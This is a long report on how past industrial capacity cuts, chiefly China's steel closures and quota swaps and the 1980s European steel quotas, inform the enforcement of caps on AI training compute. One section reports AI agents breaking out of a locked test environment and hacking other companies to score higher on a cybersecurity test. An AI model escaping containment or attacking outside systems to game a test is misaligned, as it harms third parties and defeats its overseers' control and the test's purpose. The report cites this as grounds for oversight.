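# What past industrial capacity cuts reveal about enforcing caps on AI compute

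## What a capacity cap is and what capping AI compute would mean

A capacity cap is a legal limit on how much a plant, fleet or industry can produce. China has closed steel furnaces and banned Bitcoin mining, the European Union has limited the size and engine power of its fishing boats, and governments around the world have ended production of CFCs, refrigerant gases that destroy ozone.

Some researchers now want governments to set a similar limit on the computing used to build the most advanced AI systems. Building these systems takes enormous amounts of computing, which is done on physical machines that inspectors can find and count. A larger group, which since the summer of 2026 has included the heads of several leading AI companies, wants AI development to slow down but mostly does not propose limiting computing.

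### One furnace and three kinds of limit

A furnace that could make 1 million tonnes of steel a year if it never stopped has a capacity of 1 million tonnes a year, whether it is running or cold. If it made 700,000 tonnes last year, its operating capacity was 700,000 tonnes and its idle capacity was 300,000 tonnes.

A government that wants less steel can cap capacity, output or inputs. A capacity cap requires owners to tear down or shrink their furnaces, or forbids them to build more. An output cap lets an owner keep the furnace but limits how much steel it may produce, say to 500,000 tonnes a year. An input cap limits something the furnace consumes, such as ore, coking coal or electricity, so that the owner runs short before reaching full production.

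These rules fail in different ways. A capacity cap is easy to check, since one visit shows whether a furnace is still standing, but it may not reduce steel output. The owner of ten such furnaces, three of them cold, can scrap the cold ones, report a 30% cut and pour as much steel as before. An output cap limits the steel itself, but the owner still has the means to exceed it, so an inspector has to keep watching for as long as the rule lasts. An input cap moves the checking to a supplier, perhaps the power company with its meter, but it is less effective when the owner can find a substitute or get more steel from each unit of the input.

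Any of these limits leaves a government with the same four tasks:

1. Fix a baseline, the starting figure for the cut. A 20% cut leaves this furnace with 800,000 tonnes if the government starts from capacity, and 560,000 if it starts from last year's output. Owners who see a cap coming have every reason to push the starting figure up.
2. Choose a measure. Nobody can look at a furnace and read off what it could make in a year, so regulators use a proxy measure: a quantity that is easy to count, such as the furnace's internal volume, in place of the thing they mean to limit. Owners can then look for ways to make more steel in the same volume.
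3. Verify it. Someone has to confirm that the reported furnaces are as the owner describes them, and also search for furnaces that nobody reported, which is much the harder job.
4. Punish breaches. A $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection costs a cheat $100,000 on average. If the extra steel earns more than that, the fine is just another running cost.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

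Compute is the processing that computer chips do, or their ability to do it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Developers get most of it from AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Computing speed is often measured in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, whatever hardware supplies it. Thousands of AI chips wired together in a data centre can work as a single machine.

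The chips are used for training and inference. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through a model to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, and a company may run many copies at once.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the three inputs to govern because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models can be copied by anyone who has them. A big cluster of chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of power. Owners can keep people away from their chips, others can check a count of them, and a few firms dominate production of the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues also see gaps in governing compute, because algorithms and hardware keep improving and some dangerous specialised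 models need little compute.

A company that runs a data centre produces compute, which a company that builds models uses as an input. Capping compute is therefore an indirect way to limit what the finished model can do, which is what worries people.

### How much compute a training run takes

Engineers count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second. The total for a training run is:

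total FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

The share of peak speed, or utilisation, is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

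1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly four times that total. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the thousand would cost about $31 million.

A developer with fewer chips can do the same amount of computation by running them for longer. At the same utilisation, 100 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in 300 days, and 10,000 chips can do so in three days.

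It is easy to confuse total operations with operations per second. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, a 2024 paper by the lawyers Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, describes the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 as a number of operations per second, when it is the total for a model's entire training. Reaching 10^25 operations per second would take ten billion H100s running at full speed.

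### What a compute cap could limit

A government could cap the size of a training run, the number of chips anyone holds, or the size or power supply of data centres.

A limit on training runs, measured in total FLOP, is an output cap on a single job. It leaves every chip in place and allows unlimited inference, so the industry gives up relatively little. Enforcing it requires knowing what the chips did, for how long, and whether two supposedly separate runs were halves of one. Sastry and colleagues list a way to build such a limit into the hardware, by physically restricting how chips can connect to one another so that nobody can assemble a very large cluster.

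A limit on the number of chips held is a capacity cap in the strict sense. Inspectors count the hardware and don't need to know how it is used, so the limit restricts harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

Data centres are the most visible target. Limiting their floor space caps capacity by proxy, and limiting their electricity caps an input. But newer chips tend to do more computing per watt, so a site with a fixed power supply gains compute each time its owner upgrades the chips.

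A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, combines two of these limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about the size of the worked example, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored is too slow to break the training limit unless its owner secretly links it to others. Scher and colleagues accept that a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data yield a more capable model from the same number of operations. They would therefore restrict some AI research too.

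### Why a chip is more fungible than a furnace

Something is fungible if people can switch it from one use, owner or place to another with little loss. A steel furnace is hard to switch in any of these ways, because it makes only steel, can't be lent out for a few hours, and has to be taken apart to be moved. An AI chip can train a model overnight and serve chatbot users the next morning after a change of software. Its owner can also rent it over the internet to a developer on another continent, or ship it there.

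An inspector who finds a chip therefore still does not know what it is used for. Scher and colleagues would start chip monitoring by distinguishing inference from training. They expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

A 2025 statement with more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for something milder.

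On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter with more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers fear that AI will soon automate AI research and that its abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They also think competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools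 for a deliberate slowdown. The Decoder points out that they are not calling for a stop or a pause.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and in September set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, and because of the July break-out, which he feared a more capable swarm of agents could repeat across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that pacing does not mean halting training.

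On 30 November he followed with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or internal training.
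- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Past certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

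In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman would track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and thinks their proposal amounts to no limit.

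David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small developers cannot, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already disagreed with the September plan. The White House has preferred a voluntary accord on safety practices, which six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

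Sacks's objection has some force against audits and resident evaluators, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, although Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier. It has less force against a cap that only the largest training runs could reach. But Scher and colleagues want far lower limits, including one at 16 H100s, which a small firm can afford.

Other critics think the companies offer too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows slightly when he should stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, reports that a separate demand, for a moratorium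 on new data centres, was becoming mainstream among Democrats in Congress by July.

Very little of this is a compute cap:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Compute cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | FLOP per training run, and chips held outside monitored sites | Yes, of two kinds |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Construction | Yes, on growth; existing sites keep running |
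| Tighter chip exports to China, which Amodei also wants | Chips that buyers in one country can get | For that country only |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Development of one kind of AI | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | No |
| Amodei's waiting period | How soon a new model may help build the next | No |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Models whose safety lags behind their abilities | No |
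| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability relative to people | No |
| White House accord | Nothing binding | No |

Counting chips would still not show whether a company was observing a waiting period, because the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators to tell the two apart, and calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

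## China's steel closures and replacement quotas, 2014 to 2026

China makes nearly half the world's steel, and by 2015 its mills could make far more than buyers wanted. They used 71.2% of their capacity that year, according to a briefing by China's cabinet, the State Council (2016). *Death of the Zombie Steel Firms and Reduction of Steel Excess Capacity* (Cardenas, 2019) puts the surplus at 350 million tonnes a year, half the world's surplus, and attributes much of it to easy credit, which kept "zombie" steelmakers in business when they barely earned enough to service their debts.

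To reduce surplus steel capacity, the Chinese government has used replacement quotas since 2014, which require companies to retire old furnaces before they build new ones. In February 2016 it also began a campaign to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of capacity outright within five years.

Most Chinese steel is made by turning ore and coke into liquid iron in a blast furnace, then turning the iron into steel in a converter. Electric arc furnaces, which mainly melt scrap, make about a tenth of the total.

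### How the 2016 campaign worked

The target for the first year was 45 million tonnes. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, led the work with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). They spent the first half of 2016 agreeing with the provinces on what would close, and in June each province signed a contract that listed specific firms and furnaces. Modern plants were exempt.

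The larger steel provinces mostly offered small equipment for closure. Bai and Butterworth report in *Chinese steelmaking capacity reduced in 2016 not increased* that the typical candidates were blast furnaces with an inner volume below 400 cubic metres and converters holding less than 30 tonnes.

A furnace counted as closed once its owner had dismantled it beyond recovery. Each province first checked its own closures. Then, from late August to early September, ten teams, made up mostly of ministry officials with some industry experts, toured the steel and coal provinces. They read files, held meetings and visited sites to check that the equipment was gone, and they had to list the problems they found. By the end of July the provinces had closed 21.26 million tonnes, or 47% of the year's target. Some firms had put off their closures until December, and the State Council's officials told them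 to start sooner because dismantling a plant and resettling its workers takes months.

Beijing also paid for closures. It set up a 100 billion yuan fund for laid-off steel and coal workers. In May 2016 the finance ministry sent the provinces 27.6 billion yuan of it, according to a news-agency report in the steelmaker TISCO's company newspaper (2016). Each province's share depended on how much capacity it had to close, how many workers it had to resettle and how difficult its circumstances were. A province that beat its target would earn a bonus after a year-end check. By August the government had paid out a total of 30.7 billion yuan for steel and coal, and it was holding back roughly another 20% until inspectors had accepted the closures. Officials who missed a target would have to answer for it under the contract, and their province would get less money.

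Local governments had good reasons to delay closures. *China's Industrial De-Capacity Campaign (I)* (Qi, 2017) lists slower growth, lost tax revenue, the risk of unrest and the debts that a closed mill leaves behind. The campaign gave officials a personal reason to comply, because their superiors would now judge them on closures. *Why Chinese steel output is up despite capacity cuts* (Tan, 2016) pointed out that provincial and local officials who exceeded a target stood a better chance of promotion. But their targets were in tonnes of capacity, so an official who wanted to be promoted without losing local jobs could look for idle furnaces to close.

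### Did capacity fall in 2016?

China met its 45-million-tonne target by the end of October, two months early. The State Council's *Premier Li's instructions on cutting overcapacity* (2017) puts the full-year cut at more than 65 million tonnes. Yet steel output in the first ten months was almost 1% higher than a year before. Tan partly explains this by citing Liu Zhenjiang, party secretary of the China Iron and Steel Association, who said that about 74% of the 45 million tonnes had already been out of production.

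Greenpeace East Asia (2017) judged the cuts more harshly, based on research it had commissioned from Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy. Custeel counted 85 million tonnes of closures in 2016 but found that about 73% of that capacity was already idle, so only 23 million tonnes came from working plants. Meanwhile, owners restarted 54 million tonnes of idle capacity and opened 12 million tonnes of new capacity. Greenpeace concluded that operating capacity had risen by 36.5 million tonnes, twice the United Kingdom's total capacity.

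The components in the press release do not add up to that figure. Restarts (54 million tonnes) plus new plants (12 million) minus working plants closed (23 million) is 43 million tonnes, and Greenpeace does not explain the difference. On 3 March it added a note saying that Custeel had raised concerns about inaccuracies in the definitions, data collection and calculations, and that the two were working on corrections. The steel association leads Custeel, and 15 of China's largest steelmakers help to fund it, so the note may reflect real errors, discomfort among Custeel's backers, or both.

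Bai and Butterworth, of the consultancy CRU, thought China's steel capacity had fallen in 2016, not risen as Greenpeace reported. Steel prices collapsed in the second half of 2015, and by their estimate companies shut 60 million tonnes of capacity because it was losing money, but didn't scrap the furnaces. In CRU's view, restarting those furnaces in 2016 therefore added no capacity. CRU counted 67 million tonnes eliminated in 2016, perhaps 44 million of them already idle, and a net fall of about 60 million tonnes after allowing for new plant and small gains at existing mills. Applying the same method to Greenpeace's numbers gave a fall of about 79 million tonnes.

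It takes only Greenpeace's own components to produce both answers:

| What happened in 2016 (million tonnes a year) | Effect on operating capacity | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Working plants closed | −23 | −23 |
| Idle plants closed | 0 | −62 |
| Idle plants restarted | +54 | 0 |
| New plants opened | +12 | +12 |
| Net change | +43 | −73 |

Bai and Butterworth do not show how they reached 79 rather than 73. They may have subtracted their own, smaller estimate of new plant.

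Capacity includes idle furnaces, so CRU's figures are the better guide to whether it fell. Greenpeace looked at operating capacity because it was concerned with smog, which comes only from running furnaces. Its claim that operating capacity rose on net relies on a single dataset that its compilers partly disowned. The finding that much of the closed capacity was idle is better supported, since Liu and CRU also report it, but estimates of the idle share range from about two-thirds in CRU's figures to below 40% from S&P Global, a commodity-market reporting company.

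Once inspectors had seen an idle furnace demolished, its owner could not restart it, which matters if owners could restart 54 million tonnes in one good year. But closing idle furnaces did nothing to hold down output in 2016. Tan attributed that year's output mainly to strong profit margins, and thought that even the full 150 million tonnes of cuts would mean little if steel stayed that profitable.

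### The furnaces that were not in the statistics

Some of China's steel producers had never been on any list. Induction furnaces melt scrap by passing an electric current through it. The government has been trying to eliminate the steel they produce, called *ditiaogang* ("ground bar steel"), since 2002, because the process gives little control over the metal's composition. Some of this steel is made into reinforcing bars for buildings.

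Most of these furnaces were illegal, so there was no official figure for their capacity. Tan (2017) reports estimates of 80 to 120 million tonnes of annual capacity and 30 to 50 million tonnes of production in 2016. People in the market said the National Bureau of Statistics left this steel out of its output figures.

The operators were good at getting around the rules. When the government ordered furnaces below a certain size to close, they built bigger ones. They added refining and rolling equipment to look like proper steelmakers, but the steel association said much of it was there to deceive inspectors and never ran. They kept few permanent staff and tended not to issue invoices. People in the market said the smallest operations took their furnaces apart before an inspection and reassembled them afterwards. They also described forged labels bearing the names of reputable mills.

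The crackdown that finally worked began in Jiangsu, a coastal province, on 1 December 2016, when the provincial government sent out inspection teams and ordered the operators they found to dismantle. Within days Shandong, Sichuan and Hebei had followed. The chronology in Tan (2017), in *Timeline*, shows how the central government then widened the attack:

- On 10 January 2017 the head of the steel association announced a deadline of 30 June for the complete removal of induction furnaces.
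- On 13 January MIIT prohibited scrap processors from selling to their operators.
- On 19 January Beijing told the provinces to search for unlawful steel companies and send in their names.
- On 15 February five central agencies barred banks from lending to the companies they were targeting.

In one of the first cases, Hongtai Steel, a Jiangsu company, had to seal ten furnaces with a capacity of 2 million tonnes and promise to dismantle them within the month.

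The bans on scrap and loans limited inputs, so they did not depend on an inspector arriving before the owner had hidden the furnace. They were easier to apply to *ditiaogang* than they would have been to ordinary steel, because the government wanted to eliminate the whole trade and did not have to decide how much scrap each operator should get. But a loophole remained, because in February 2017 the steel association published a list of permitted uses for induction furnaces, including casting and stainless steel. After that, an inspector who found a furnace had to know what its owner was making in it.

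Closing these furnaces raised recorded steel output. If an illegal furnace that made 1 million tonnes a year closes and its customers turn to a legal mill, the country makes the same amount of steel, but the official figure rises by 1 million tonnes. By the end of February 2017 the price of reinforcing bar in Beijing had jumped 32%, which gave legal mills a strong reason to fill the gap. Mills said they were running harder and buying richer ore to get more iron from each furnace.

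Official steel output rose by 120 million tonnes, from 808 million in 2016 to a record 928 million in 2018. If induction furnaces had been making 30 to 50 million tonnes, their customers' switch to legal mills explains at most about two-fifths of that rise. The switch could explain the whole rise only if the furnaces had been running at full capacity and the highest estimates of that capacity were right. So China very probably made more steel in 2018 than in 2016, even though it had officially removed over 115 million tonnes of capacity by the end of 2017.

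### Satellites and electricity records

By then the closures had made steelmaking lucrative again. Lyu Guixin, an inspector at MIIT, told a forum in March 2019 that the industry's profits had risen 39.3% in 2018 to 470.4 billion yuan and that some companies were trying to expand. Lyu promised random inspections in the provinces most prone to illegal steelmaking, backed by satellite images and electricity records, according to the state news agency's report of the speech (Xinhua, 2019). Induction furnaces and electric arc furnaces both run on electricity, so a large power bill at a supposedly closed plant is good evidence that someone has reopened it.

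In 2019 the Ministry of Natural Resources was already checking 885 steel companies every quarter with ordinary and thermal satellite images, according to SMM's *Last year, 885 iron and steel enterprises were monitored by satellite* (2020). It also monitored 568 other firms, apparently makers of induction-furnace steel. The deadline for closing all such firms had passed two years earlier, so the ministry presumably wanted to make sure they stayed closed.

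A group of Chinese researchers tested how well satellite thermal images can identify steelworks. They used images taken by the American satellite Landsat 8 between March and May, set a temperature threshold based on known steelworks, and flagged every location that was hotter. They then compared each flagged location with sharper photographs and with maps of known steel plants and induction-furnace sites. Overall, the method was right 88.15% of the time, measured against the results of earlier monitoring.

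That is useful for deciding where to send an inspector, but an error rate of about one in eight is too high to convict anyone. The figure also combines false alarms with missed plants, and missed plants matter far more to a government hunting hidden furnaces. Both heat and electricity data also miss idle furnaces, because a cold furnace gives off no heat and draws almost no power. Confirming that an owner has destroyed a furnace therefore still requires a visit or a very clear photograph.

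### How a replacement quota works

The closure campaign was meant to shrink the industry once. Replacement quotas were meant to stop it growing back while letting companies modernise. The 2017 version of the rules, MIIT's *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法* (Measures for Capacity Replacement in the Steel Industry), applied from January 2018 and worked like this:

1. A company chooses an old furnace to retire. It has to appear on a list of smelting equipment that the provinces and the agency for state-owned companies filed with the State Council in 2016, unless it was a legal addition after that. Furnaces that already counted towards the closure campaign do not qualify, and neither do those that had earned closure money, made *ditiaogang* or had already lost their main equipment.
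2. An official table converts the furnace's size into tonnes a year. A converter that holds 80 tonnes counts as 1 million tonnes of steel a year, whatever it really makes.
3. The company divides that figure by a ratio to find how much new capacity it may build.
4. It sends a plan to the industry department of its province, which checks the plan and publishes it. A company with nothing to retire can buy quota from another company, even in a different province.
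5. The owner demolishes the old furnace before the new one starts up. The province where the old furnace stands supervises the demolition, and MIIT checks a sample of the published plans.

Suppose a mill near Beijing wanted to replace two 80-tonne converters, which the table lists at a combined 2 million tonnes a year. The replacement ratio in that region was 1.25 to 1, so the mill could build 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 million tonnes of new capacity, exactly the table's figure for one 150-tonne converter. On paper, capacity would fall by 400,000 tonnes, or 20%.

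Combined vessel size has fallen much less, by 6%, from 160 tonnes of steel in the old pair to 150 in the new converter. This is possible because the table's capacity figures are based on fewer batches a year for a large converter, about 10,700 for the new one against 12,500 for each of the old. If the mill's engineers can run the new converter as fast as the old ones, it will make 1.875 million tonnes a year and most of the cut will disappear. Similarly, an owner who retired two blast furnaces of 1,000 cubic metres each at this ratio could build one of about 1,880.

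MIIT has raised the ratio several times since the system began. The 2014 ratios come from *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?*, an analysis by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), and the 2021 and 2026 ratios come from SMM's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules* (2026).

| Rules of | Regions with the worst air pollution | Everywhere else |
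|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 2017 | 1.25 : 1 | anything above 1 : 1 |
| 2021 | 1.5 : 1 | 1.25 : 1 |
| 2026 | 1.5 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 |

Each version of the rules since 2017 has had easier terms for some projects. Under the 2017 rules, a company could replace its own converter with an electric arc furnace at a ratio of 1 to 1 if it also scrapped the blast furnace and coke ovens that had served the converter. From 2021, mergers qualified for a lower ratio.

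### How the quotas let capacity grow

Between 2016 and 2024, companies published plans to build about 430 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity and retire about 470 million, according to figures a steel-research institute gave the state newspaper Economic Daily (Zhou 2026, *钢铁行业产能置换重启 按下减量提质加速键*). On average, they planned to retire 1.09 tonnes for each tonne built, less than the 1.25 required in the most polluted regions from the start. On paper, the industry still shrank by about 40 million tonnes.

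Zhang (2024), writing for S&P Global, found that China's steelmaking capacity grew. S&P's analysts estimated a net increase of 42 million tonnes in 2019 and 15 million in 2020. From the start of 2021 to August 2024, they counted 153 million tonnes of new capacity and 133 million tonnes of closures.

One reason was that the 2017 rules let owners count idle furnaces. The rules excluded a furnace that its owner had already dismantled, but not one that had been idle for years. If the mill near Beijing had not used its two old converters since 2012, it could still have exchanged them for the right to build a working one, and real output could have risen by 1.6 million tonnes while the official count fell. Zhang reports that some of the replaced plants had stopped running long before 2019.

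The new plants could also produce more than the table's figures. Zhang's market sources said many mills can produce up to 150% of their design capacity by using better technology and adding more scrap. At that rate, the new converter in the example would make 2.4 million tonnes a year, more than the official capacity of the two it replaced. A ratio of 1.25 is too low to offset the extra output, and a ratio of 1.5 would only hold output to the old converters' official capacity.

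Companies could also trade quotas. In principle this helps, because a failing mill has a reason to close if it can sell its quota to a better one. But it also meant that furnaces with no value as equipment were worth money for their quotas. Owners split up the capacity of a retired plant, used part of it and kept the rest for later. Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026) mentions quotas that changed hands repeatedly. Somebody had to track which furnace each permit was based on. Under the 2017 rules, companies could be punished for using the same furnace twice, so MIIT evidently knew that this could happen.

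Provincial officials were supposed to catch all this, but CREA notes that local governments often cared more about investment and jobs than about closing capacity. A province that approved a generous swap gained a new steelworks, while the resulting lower prices hurt mills all over China. Greenpeace had similarly complained in 2017 that local governments shielded zombie mills.

The 2017 rules were vague about penalties and set no fine. A company that cheated faced "joint punishment" by several agencies under existing law. A province that failed to supervise would be ordered to correct the problem and, in serious cases, publicly reprimanded, and the officials responsible could also face action. In *Pause on steel projects shows challenges of China’s green transition*, Jing lists lax supervision, weak penalties and local officials' mistakes in assessing capacity among the reasons the system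 underperformed.

China's total steel capacity is still unclear. People in the market told Zhang in 2024 that it was probably 1.25 to 1.3 billion tonnes a year. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* puts it at 1.14 billion for the same year and shows a slight fall since 2021, whereas S&P found a rise. Despite that fall, the OECD writes that the goal of a net reduction "proved elusive". The estimates differ by more than 100 million tonnes, as much as the lower end of the whole 2016 target, largely because nobody can say what a given furnace's maximum output is.

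### The suspension of 2024 and the rules of May 2026

On 23 August 2024 MIIT stopped all new swaps. *China's MIIT suspends steel capacity replacement* (Ouyang, 2024) quotes the notice, in which MIIT blamed inadequate implementation and an imperfect system of supervision. MIIT would treat any province that kept publishing swap plans as adding capacity illegally, and would name it as a bad example. Traders told Zhang that the decision came too late. Companies already planned to open another 201 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity by the end of 2026 and close a similar amount, though some of Zhang's sources doubted that they could finish with demand so weak.

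The suspension lasted 21 months. MIIT issued new rules on 18 May 2026, and its own explanation, China Electronics News' *提升产能治理精准化水平，加快促进钢铁行业减量提质* (2026), reads in places like a list of the tricks that companies had used:

- Capacity that belongs to a "zombie" company and has been out of use for a long time no longer earns a quota.
- After a two-year transition, companies can no longer trade quotas with each other. Capacity can pass from one company to another only through a real merger, and a company that splits itself into several legal entities and then merges them again does not qualify.
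- A plan expires after 24 months unless construction has begun. Leftover pieces of quota from older plans lapse too if the owner has not assigned them to a project within that time.
- A stainless-steel maker may have only as many induction furnaces as its other equipment needs, because companies had a way to add steelmaking capacity under the name of "alloy melting".

Steelmakers across China must now close 1.5 tons of old capacity for every ton they build, or 1.25 tons for mergers. Zhou reports that some electric furnaces for high-grade special steel can still replace old capacity one for one, as can projects that cut carbon emissions by at least 60%.

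A furnace's right to a quota must still trace back to the 2016 list. This keeps companies from inventing old furnaces, but anyone who got an exaggerated entry onto the list ten years ago can still benefit from it. MIIT also still leaves supervision to the provinces. Their industry departments must now check every year whether companies have carried out their plans and report to MIIT, so the provinces are still evaluating their own work.

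Almost a month after the new rules took effect, CREA could find only one published plan, for a project that was already planned before the suspension. Tighter rules may be the reason, but it may also be that few companies want to build steelworks in the current market. The OECD thinks China could open up to 38.6 million tonnes of new capacity by 2028, but cannot yet tell how much will close in exchange.

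Meanwhile, the government and the industry have turned to restraining output directly. In Hebei, which makes about a fifth of China's steel, the number of steel companies fell from 123 in 2011 to 39 in 2024, yet output kept climbing through years of closures and swaps. Jing writes that it began to fall only in 2021, when the authorities brought in stricter limits on production. The pressure has been softer in 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* that the steel association has urged about 45 large mills to match production to their orders. National output fell by 3% in the first half of the year, but steel consumption fell by 3.6%, and stocks at the big mills reached a three-year high.

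Checks by local officials are weak evidence of a cut when their province gains from the plant they are checking.

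## Europe's steel production quotas in the 1980s

Western Europe had a steel surplus a generation before China did. In October 1980 the European Commission, the executive of what is now the European Union, began limiting how much steel companies in nine countries could produce. The Commission checked compliance itself, and it could inspect a company's books and fine it without going through a national government that might own the company.

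The surplus dated from 1974, when demand fell while governments were helping steelmakers to modernise. New plants opened and old ones stayed open (Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán, 2021, *Industrial policy and competition policy*). By 1980 the nine countries could make 202 million tonnes of crude steel a year, and the Commission considered 52 million tonnes of that capacity surplus. Steelmakers had tried voluntary limits through their association, Eurofer, but these collapsed in 1980 after the German company Klöckner and a group of independent Italian mills refused to accept their shares.

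The Commission then turned to Article 58 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (EUR-Lex). This allowed it to impose production quotas if falling demand had caused a "manifest crisis" and the Council of member states' ministers agreed. Germany alone objected at first, according to Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament. It gave way as its steelmakers in the Ruhr ran short of money. The quotas were meant to last nine months but stayed in place for nearly eight years.

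### How the Commission calculated a quota

The Commission based each company's quota on its production between July 1977 and June 1980. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (Reischl, 1981), written to advise the European Court of Justice on a quota dispute, describes the method. For October, the Commission took the company's highest October output in those three years, and it did the same for November and December. It added the three figures to get a reference figure for the quarter, then subtracted a percentage that varied by quarter and product group.

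Suppose a company's best October, November and December outputs were 100,000, 90,000 and 80,000 tonnes. Its reference figure would be 270,000 tonnes, and a 20% reduction would give it a quota of 216,000. The rules also allowed a 3% margin, and a company could carry part of any unused quota into the next quarter.

This was a generous baseline. Few companies had their best October, November and December in the same year, so a nominal 20% cut was usually smaller when measured against what they had actually made in any one year. The reference years also overlapped with the voluntary limits, so a company that had ignored them entered the new system with a higher baseline than if it had complied.

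A separate delivery quota capped the share of its output that a company could sell inside the Community, based on its past split between home sales and exports. Without it, a company could have shifted its exports onto the crowded home market. In a judgment published by the legal database BAILII, the court held the Commission liable for keeping an inappropriate ratio between production and delivery quotas.

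### Maximum possible production

The Commission measured capacity by "maximum possible production", the most a company could make in a calendar year at the rate it was likely to run its plant. This can be lower than capacity in the strict sense.

A company could get a higher reference figure if approved new plant raised its maximum possible production at least 15% above the 1979 level. Krupp, a German steelmaker that had started up a new pre-heating furnace at its strip mill after 1 July 1980, reported a rise of 9.35% for 1980. It wanted the Commission to count the furnace as if it had run all year and to ignore the special steels that the mill also rolled, which took longer than ordinary steel. That would have made the rise more than 18.7%.

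Reischl sided with the Commission, reasoning that the quotas were meant to reduce the steel reaching the market and so should follow real production. For early 1981 the Commission accepted a 16.98% rise in capacity and raised Krupp's quota. The same furnace had added 9%, 17% or 19% to the company's capacity, depending on how capacity was defined.

In December 1980 the European Commission supplemented these estimates by sending companies printed sheets describing their equipment and giving them 15 days to correct any errors. *Commission Decision No 3316/80/ECSC* (1980) called for physical details, such as the diameter of a blast furnace's hearth and the size of each batch of steel, along with the hours that workers had staffed each installation and what it had produced. An inspector could measure a hearth and compare the capacity a company claimed for a furnace with that of similar furnaces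 elsewhere.

### What inspectors could examine

The Commission already charged a levy on steel production and had rules for checking it, but it judged them too weak to police quotas. From November 1980, companies had to show inspectors these records for the current year and the six before it, under the European Commission's *Commission Decision No 2795/80/ECSC* (1980):

- the numbered and dated record of every cast of steel
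- invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen
- the manpower log
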